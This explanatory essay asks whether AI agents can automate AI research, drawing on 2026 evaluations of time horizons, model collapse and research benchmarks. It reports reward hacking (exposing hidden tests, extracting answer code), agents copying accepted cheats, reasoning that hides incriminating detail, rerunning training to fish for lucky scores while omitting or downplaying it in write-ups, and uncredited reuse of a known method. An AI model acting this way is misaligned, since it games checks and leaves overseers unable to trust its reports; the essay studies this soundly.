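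The newest models are better here too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of completed actions or verification. Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a web search and the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the fault ten times as often. OpenAI selected these cases for difficulty, so they don't show how often either model misreports ordinary work.

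### Do small errors add up to certain failure?

Suppose an AI gets each step of a 500-step project right 99 per cent of the time. If every step has to be right, the project succeeds with probability $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent. This looks like a decisive objection to long autonomous projects.

If tests and reviews catch and repair nine errors in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1 per cent per step to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of success rises to $0.999^{500}$, or about 61 per cent. With the same checks, a project ten times as long is back at 0.7 per cent. Because errors compound, a long project's chance of success depends heavily on the rate of errors that nobody catches.

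The calculation also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. That is reasonable for random slips, such as copying a number wrongly, but many errors cluster because a model is good at some kinds of work and bad at others. Suppose the uncorrected error rate is 0.1 per cent per step in half of all projects and 1.9 per cent in the other half, so that the average is still 1 per cent. About 30 per cent of 500-step projects would then succeed, because the first half would succeed 61 per cent of the time and the second half almost never. Predicting how many projects will fail therefore requires knowing how the errors are distributed as well as their average rate.

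Whether an agent recovers from an error depends mostly on whether the error leaves a visible trace. If a program crashes, the agent can read the error message, change the code and run it again. If the agent accidentally puts the test questions into the training data, the experiment still runs but produces a misleadingly high score, and later steps build on it. Checks that catch nine errors in ten will mostly catch the visible kind, so doubling the number of checks may not remove the rest.

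It would help if models could find their own mistakes by rereading their work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly revises its own text, the gains usually stop within a few rounds. But the evidence it cites is from 2023, and newer models check themselves better on some problems. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spells the word out letter by letter and counts correctly. This works because spelling gives the model a procedure for checking its answer, but no comparable procedure exists for deciding whether an experiment was worth running.

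### Time horizons

METR has the best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish them much sooner than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, has each agent try every task six times, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

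The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates that these horizons doubled about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months on the older trend. It forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. If failures came only from random uncorrected errors, each doubling of the horizon would mean models had halved their errors per hour of human-equivalent work. On the same assumption, if every five minutes of human work counts as one step, a model with an 11-hour horizon has an even chance of completing about 130 steps, which implies an uncorrected error rate of roughly 0.5 per cent per step.

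An even chance isn't much use if nobody can tell which half of the results to trust, so METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon. The gap between the two contains information about the errors themselves. If an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, the ratio of the horizons would always be

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1$$

The measured gap is often much wider. METR's initial estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success and just over one hour at 80 per cent, a ratio of about 14. METR later corrected a mistake in its measurements, but only a very large correction would bring the ratio down to the 3 or so that random errors at a steady rate would produce. Such errors therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

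METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that its failures depended largely on the task. The model had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

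Clustered failures mean that far more long projects succeed than the 99 per cent calculation predicts, but they also make repetition less useful. If an agent had an independent 50 per cent chance of success on every attempt at a task, and a perfect test could identify the successes, five attempts would solve 97 per cent of tasks. GPT-5 would not solve much more than two thirds of two-hour tasks however many attempts it had, because it fails the other third every time. A second copy of the same model, asked to check the work, may well miss the mistakes the first copy made.

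Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* suggested that the gap might exist because noise had inflated the 50 per cent figure for Opus 4.6. The two horizons had previously grown in step, and the model's 80 per cent figure was close to the earlier trend for that horizon. Noise could explain part of the gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more, so a few lucky successes on long tasks can move the estimate a lot.

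In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* puts Claude Mythos's 80 per cent horizon at three to four hours, but it is an AI-generated news item and so a weak source. If that figure is roughly right, the strongest models of mid-2026 could do about half a day's work with fair reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

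The tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear instructions and a program that marks the answer. METR finds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. An agent with a four-hour horizon on such tasks therefore cannot necessarily replace a researcher for four hours.

### When the agent cheats on the test

Time horizons became harder to measure when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more reward hacking in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In some tasks, Sol submitted intermediate answers containing code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

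How should one score a task on which the agent cheated? METR tried three ways:

- **Count it as a failure**, which is METR's usual rule. The 50 per cent horizon is then about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5 to 40.
- **Count it as a success.** The horizon exceeds 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure.
- **Discard it.** The horizon is 71 hours, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

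Counting an attempt that used a shortcut as a failure could understate the agent's ability, because it might otherwise have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting numbers as robust, but it still concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

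A lab that relied on Sol for research would have the same difficulty. When an experiment reached its target, the lab would still have to find out how. This is worse than ordinary hallucination in one respect, because a model that looks for weaknesses in a check will produce the errors that the check misses. The assumption that checks catch nine errors in ten therefore fails when the lab most relies on it.

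Training can reduce the behaviour, at least in tests. OpenAI gave its models some extremely difficult security problems with tempting shortcuts available. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcuts in 55.4 per cent of runs, and its successor Astra never did. Astra solved the problem honestly 1.3 per cent of the time and mostly just failed, which is better than cheating when a model can't do a task. OpenAI warns that a zero in this test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. It also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning, so if a later model does cheat, its reasoning may not reveal it as reliably.

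### Agents checking other agents

The natural answer to unreliable agents is to use more of them. One writes the code, another reviews it, and others repeat the experiment. If their errors are independent, few will go unnoticed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested a part of this idea that people seldom question, that agents become more reliable when they see one another's work. The study ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six frontier models.

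The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one of the tests because the test was faulty. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions prohibited. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, a model in the same family as Sol, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed them in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

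Rejecting the cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests two reasons why agents copy cheats. An "accepted" label works as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. Agents can also learn the method from the record, even when the cheat is rejected, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass.

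The cheating also spread through larger groups. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. This undermines the use of many agents to check a result, which relies on the agents acting independently. If ten agents work separately and each has a 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that all ten cheat is negligible, but their agreement is almost worthless as evidence if they have all seen the same accepted cheat.

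But Vaid also found several remedies. When one cheater appeared in a team, 61 of 80 other agents cheated. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent gave a warning naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record. A fresh agent that took over a new problem with only the notes of a predecessor that had seen a cheat was barely more likely to cheat than one whose predecessor had seen none (39 per cent against 32). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Anthropic model or setting, since Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

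The reviewer in that experiment let through almost no cheats, so the team's accepted output stayed nearly clean and the harm was wasted work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, which may be unusually easy for a reviewer to judge. A lab can hide rejected work from other agents, start new tasks with a clean context and mix models from different developers, none of which requires a scientific breakthrough. But agents that share everything do not check each other's work independently, even if there are a million of them.

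### Training on their own output

Even if every project went well, errors might build up from one generation of models to the next. A lab that runs short of human writing can train a new model on text from the old one, but researchers have found that this can degrade the models, a problem they call model collapse. Suppose one in every thousand medical texts that a model writes mentions some rare disease, and its successor is trained only on a thousand of those texts. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. In that case, the successor has no examples of the disease to learn from, and neither does any later model trained in the same way. Over many generations, common cases replace rare ones in the training text.

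*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats this as a separate limit on self-improvement, one that would affect even a model with perfect knowledge of its own workings. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a more basic objection. A successor that learns to reproduce its predecessor's output exactly is only a copy, and if it reproduces the output inexactly, nothing in the process makes the difference an improvement. If the same family of models both proposes and judges the changes, a rising score may only mean that the models' proposals and judgements increasingly agree.

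This is a strong argument against a closed loop. Labs don't have to close the loop, however, and Zenil and colleagues work out how much outside information is enough. In their simplest model, generation $t$ learns from a mixture in which a share $\alpha_t$ comes from the outside world and the rest from its predecessor. The fraction of the original error that remains is

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s<t} (1-\alpha_s)$$

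With 10 per cent outside data each time, about 35 per cent of the error remains after ten generations and 0.5 per cent after fifty. The error can still disappear eventually if the outside share shrinks towards zero, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are sufficient, but if the share halves every time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), about 29 per cent of the error remains for ever. As with Ord's generation times, the result depends on whether the infinite sum of the shares is finite. The formula shows how correction accumulates, but it leaves out the sampling noise that makes the rare disease vanish, so it does not prove that any particular amount of real data is safe.

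The outside information doesn't have to be human writing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from the program that marks the answers. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts and is trained only on the successes, the training data is better than the model's average output. Proof checkers can verify mathematics, software tests can check code, and experiments can test claims about the world. Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as real correction. They claim that self-improvement needs something that can prove the current model wrong, which doesn't have to be a human. Frontier labs already use such checks, so model collapse by itself gives little reason to expect AI research to stall.

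How far AI research can rely on checks depends on how accurate they are, and harder problems require more accurate checks. Imagine a check that accepts every good idea and one in a hundred bad ones. If 5 per cent of a model's ideas are good, then 84 per cent of the accepted ideas are good. If only one idea in a thousand is good, which may be closer to the truth for important discoveries, just 9 per cent of the accepted ideas are good. Generating more ideas wouldn't raise that proportion, and training the model on the accepted ideas would mostly teach it to produce bad ideas that pass the check.

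A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, which helps explain why AI could go so far in mathematics with little supervision. Software tests are less reliable, as Sol's exploits show. In AI research itself, an agent can quickly confirm that a program runs faster or that a small model's score has gone up. It is much harder to establish whether a new training method will still help at a hundred times the scale, because small runs can give misleading results and a large run takes a great deal of computing power. Hallucination and cheating are therefore most likely to hold AI back where a reliable check takes a lot of computing power.

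## Does strength in coding carry over to other kinds of reasoning?

The quick, reliable checks that catch mistakes also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Code suits this method because a computer can test it in seconds. A manager who plans a product launch may wait two years to learn whether the plan worked, and even then colleagues can disagree about whether the plan or the market was responsible. Sceptics conclude that the recent gains in coding are weak evidence that AI will make similar gains in strategy, management or much of science.

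### Why slow feedback holds training back

Suppose one approach to a task works 55 per cent of the time and another works 50 per cent. Finding out which is better, to the usual statistical standard, takes about 1,600 tries of each. Copies of a coding agent can make those 3,200 attempts in an afternoon, but hardly any company will ever launch 3,200 products. A company also can't easily compare two plans by launching the same product twice, since the first launch changes the market for the second.

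Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that developers also make up for a shortage of human examples in mathematics and coding by having models invent problems and keep those with verified answers. Games offer similarly fast practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours. For messier work, sceptics argue that a model must understand a workplace before it can simulate one realistically, but needs realistic workplace data to gain that understanding.

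Under this mechanism, checkable skills should improve first, but other skills could improve too. Practice on code might teach a model habits that help elsewhere, such as splitting a problem into parts, and developers can pay people to mark work that no program can.

### Does each skill need its own data?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thinks the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many separate skills, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters. People learn these skills by experience and have never written down much of what they know, but even a model that can learn from fewer examples would need some examples of these skills.

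Reed uses TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, as an example. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, he suspects that a lab would need months of recordings to begin, that its first attempt at training on them would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

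Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to quickly find a more efficient way of learning. People show that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the driverless-car company Waymo needed. Davidson argues that an AI able to learn law, computer games and drug discovery quickly would probably have mastered a general method of learning, which it could apply to new fields with only a little human data to confirm that the method works.

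The driving example somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because a teenager has had about sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching traffic before the first lesson. But a pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, so the example still supports Davidson's claim that a learner with enough background needs few new examples. Reed's argument has a similar gap, because TSMC's engineers learned their jobs by doing the work, not from recordings of every colleague. An AI that learned as efficiently as they did could do the same, and its many copies could pool what each had learned.

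Experience in the industry favours Reed for now. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for frontier AI companies. He says human expertise is a severe bottleneck, because building a good environment for teaching models to resist attacks requires expert attackers, of whom there are very few. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Dwarkesh Patel suspects they will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that driverless cars have taken decades to develop because safety limits the speed of each round of learning.

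Reed and Davidson disagree mostly about timing. If Davidson is right, skills could spread from AI research to most other work within months, whereas on Reed's view this would take years. AI could still become very capable on Reed's view, but a runaway that takes everyone by surprise would be much less likely.

### How a loop can run on narrow skills alone

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI capability. Narrow capability, $C_1$, is the ability to find better algorithms. Broad capability, $C_2$, is the ability to do work that people in the wider economy pay for. Better algorithms may raise both, but only $C_1$ helps find the next improvement.

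Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement rises when efficiency is 1 per cent higher, with people and chips held fixed. Efficiency accelerates by itself if $\mathcal{E}$ is above 1. This is the earlier threshold in a different arrangement, and broad capability does not appear in it. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is

$$\mathcal{E} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

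Here $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$ is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency, and the second term measures how that response changes as efficiency grows. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.2, AI research is accelerating. But if the response shrinks by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency, the sum is 0.7, and broad progress slows down even while the algorithms improve faster and faster.

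The response could shrink if practical fields lacked training data. If AI discovered the general method of learning that Davidson expects, the response would grow and the second term would be positive.

The narrow loop may also produce only a growth spurt, which ends when the parts that AI can't improve hold back the rest. The economists give an example in which the computing costs of two necessary processes add up:

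$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

AI improves the efficiency of one process, $A_2$, but not of the other, $A_1$. If each process initially costs 50 units, the gains run out quickly:

| Improvement in $A_2$ | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Gain from a further 1 per cent in $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 + 50 = 100 | 1 | 0.50 per cent |
| Tenfold | 50 + 5 = 55 | 1.8 times | 0.09 per cent |
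| Hundredfold | 50 + 0.5 = 50.5 | 1.98 times | 0.01 per cent |

However good AI becomes at the part it can improve, the other part still takes 50 of the original 100 units, so efficiency can at most double. The limit depends on the initial split. If the part AI can't improve took only 1 of the 100 units, efficiency could rise a hundredfold before the loop stalled, which would be a very large change in AI.

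Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, than with designing new architectures. How soon a spurt stalls therefore depends on how well AI handles work that is hard to check. Several fields outside AI research now offer evidence on this.

### Mathematics

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. These proofs show that models can reason well about more than code.

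But mathematics is also the field most like coding. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. So these successes might show only that training works wherever a checker exists.

The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof and gives no credit for a promising start. A model can't learn to prove the Riemann hypothesis from rewards for proving it, because it gets no reward until it succeeds. It has to practise on easier problems and then apply what it learned to one that nobody has solved. This is real transfer, but only from easy mathematics to hard mathematics. Human mathematicians also posed the problems, and a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving.

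By this standard the gap with coding has closed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models took 30 hours to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a proof checker can verify, and also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The physics is slightly harder to check automatically, although much theoretical physics consists of calculations that other people can repeat.

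### Learning an unfamiliar game

If AI could learn unfamiliar activities through practice, as people learn a new job, it would depend less on data that developers prepare in advance. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game in which a player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played 30 times without improving their scores, even though they took notes and knew that only the last fifth of the games counted. An expert human completed 20 objectives, far more than any of the models.

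The models made poor use of their cards and rarely tried a new deck, although the best deck may be worth twice as much as the worst. Even a guide with an experienced player's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI took this as evidence that models are still fairly limited by what they trained on.

The result was out of date within about three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives when it had ten games instead of two, and other frontier models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that collects that researcher's reports, Astra got perfect scores in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best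 human player had found the same trick, but Epoch has since banned the card because it lets a player skip most of the strategy.

Labs can train models on similar games, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a model can learn anything new. Such training would also raise the score of a model that had only two games, so the gain from practice, which compares a model with itself, is better evidence.

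Other games show the same trend. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, they still win at most 20 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns small interactive worlds without instructions. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent a few months later, and nearly 100 per cent with a custom adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed, so it wasn't succeeding just by trying everything.

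These results weaken the claim that AI can't learn outside its training data. They are less relevant to jobs in which nobody keeps score.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to strategy than coding is. A forecaster has to weigh scattered, unreliable evidence about politics, business and science, and may wait months to learn the outcome. But forecasts can eventually be checked, and developers can also train a model on old questions, provided its earlier training data didn't include the answers.

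AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

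Forecasting is evidence that AI can exercise judgement on messy real-world questions. It also suggests that feedback can be useful even when it is delayed. But estimating the chance that a company will enter a market is only part of deciding whether it should, and the decision also affects what happens next.

### Work that people have to judge

In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and product designs. The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each result with the original professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

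The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, partly thanks to better tools and a second agent that criticised drafts. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score therefore doubled about every three months, on work that no program can mark reliably.

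The Center for AI Safety tried to build such a program. It gave an AI judge the professional software needed to inspect the work, and adjusted it until its pass rates for older models matched those of human judges. The AI judge then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3 per cent. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and examine the 3D file to notice this.

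This is the difficulty that the sceptics' mechanism predicts. If a lab used that judge as the reward, training could favour attractive fakes over good designs. Yet the scores from human judges rose, so models can improve at such work without a perfect automatic check.

The rise may have come from general ability carrying over from coding and other training, or from labs buying data for design, animation and the other types of project. The difference matters for runaway self-improvement because transfer would happen as fast as models improve, while buying expert data takes people and time. Comparing scores by type of project would help tell which happened, since similar gains in every type would suggest transfer and large gains in only a few would suggest targeted training.

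Models have progressed less in work that requires more judgement. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from their own workplace and marked the results as they would an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the requirements, but every task would still have needed revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. When Astra ran a small pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

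Hong (2026) followed this up in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of six newer and older models met the employee standard. The pass mark was 100 per cent, so this result would not show any improvement below that level. Hong and colleagues had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the remaining set difficult.

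Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, describes the newest Claude in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer tasks, but well behind them in some important areas. He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. They are presumably also harder to turn into a training reward.

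### Planning and running a business

The 2026 upgrade from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 allows a fairly direct comparison between coding and other skills. The score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 69.2 to 80.3 per cent, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. The score on the Remote Labor Index nearly doubled. But in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated business, Fable 5 finished its best run with $5,680, slightly less than the older model's $5,787, according to Agentpedia.

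More thinking didn't help either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes that the model did best in Vending-Bench at high rather than maximum effort. A comparison of best runs is noisy, and one flat result can't establish a general limit, but it does show that a model can get much better at coding without getting better at running a business, even in a simulation that tracks the money exactly.

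Newer models do better in ORGWorld, a different simulation that gives agents a nine-hour working day with changing responsibilities, company rules and little direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Thirteen of the 18 models completed less than 20 per cent.

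The gap with coding is therefore closing in most work that people can grade, including some that takes them hours to judge. The evidence is weakest for long-term strategy. A simulated day or business ends with a score, and its designers set the success criteria in advance. A company's ten-year plan has no final score or preset criteria, and AI has not been making such plans long enough for anyone to know how they turn out.

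## Can AI carry out AI research from idea to result?

AI research combines work that a program can grade with work that takes judgement. Suppose a lab's models make too many mistakes in long calculations. A researcher has to choose a question, such as whether the training data is at fault, and think of a remedy. They then have to implement it in code, train a model with it and interpret the result, which may look good only because one run was lucky. Throughout, they have to judge when to stop, either because the answer is clear or because the approach isn't working.

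Implementation is the easiest of these jobs to test on its own. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 19 known improvements from the NanoGPT speed contest. Some agents got no hint, while others got pseudocode, a description or a short paper explaining the improvement. If an agent fails even with the explanation, the problem is implementation, because the agent was given the idea. Models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even with detailed hints. In 2026 several groups tested much more of the research process.

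### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests every part of research except choosing the question. Agents try to invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented and that the agents have never seen.

The hidden method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on its own mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program learns only that the whole program failed. SDPO also uses feedback such as error messages:

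1. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, for example that line 12 divided by zero.
2. The same model goes through its attempt again with the feedback in view. At each word, it calculates which words it would now consider likely.
3. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions, made without the feedback, towards the ones it made with it.

If line 12 divides a total by the length of a list, the error message makes the model less likely to write that line without first checking that the list isn't empty. Training carries this change over to new problems, where the model has no error message. The model can therefore learn which part of an answer to change from a single failure, without a stronger model as its teacher.

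Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, or about four months on one chip, and no internet access. They had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong baseline. Epoch measured each agent's gain over the baseline as a share of SDPO's gain. If the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO 60, for example, an agent that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15 per cent of the gain.

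On a generous count, Sol achieved 35 per cent. But its method made training much slower, and extra training time gives a method an unfair advantage over its rival. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, Sol's share dropped to 15 per cent. Even that seems to have come from existing methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique was practically useless, and Owen (2026) puts its share at 2 per cent in the full report, published under the same title.

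Both agents claimed more. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones. Training involves chance, so two runs of the same method end with slightly different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above a typical run, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. The transcripts show that both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

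The agents also described their mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Little of this was strictly false, but Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which is the work a lab would hope to avoid by using agents.

While Epoch was finishing its report, developers released newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and so probably didn't have to invent the method. None of them did as well as the original researchers. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Fable 5 also did worse than the researchers, even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

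Fable 5.1's failure is the most informative because the idea was known to be good. A bad experimental result means that either the idea or the implementation is wrong, and a program can run without an error message yet lack a detail on which the whole gain depends. There was good reason to suspect the code, but Fable 5.1 dropped the idea instead.

Fable 5's result deserves less weight than Sol's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5's 2 per cent result may partly reflect these restrictions.

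### Two unpublished questions

In a project called CRUX, Kirgis and colleagues removed even the score that InnovationEval had given agents to raise. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, and the original authors graded its work as they would grade a conference submission. These graders had spent months on the same question.

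One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. A hospital might need one if it trained a model on adults and then used it on children.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with full access to the web, rented chips for experiments and $3,000 to spend on its own thinking. It had five days, later extended to six. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Apart from extending the deadline, the researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran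 the agents and to ask for more readable papers.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1. The graders objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and dense prose. The detector agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this inference "a huge leap".

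Both graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas in experiments that were too small, and dropped them when they saw no effect.

An agent that drops ideas after one small experiment will throw away most of its good ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a new method raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, and an agent tests the old and new methods on 50 examples each. By the usual statistical standard, the experiment will detect the improvement only about 17 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take nearly 400 examples for each method. These agents also tried their most ambitious idea first, so dropping ideas this way left them with their least interesting one.

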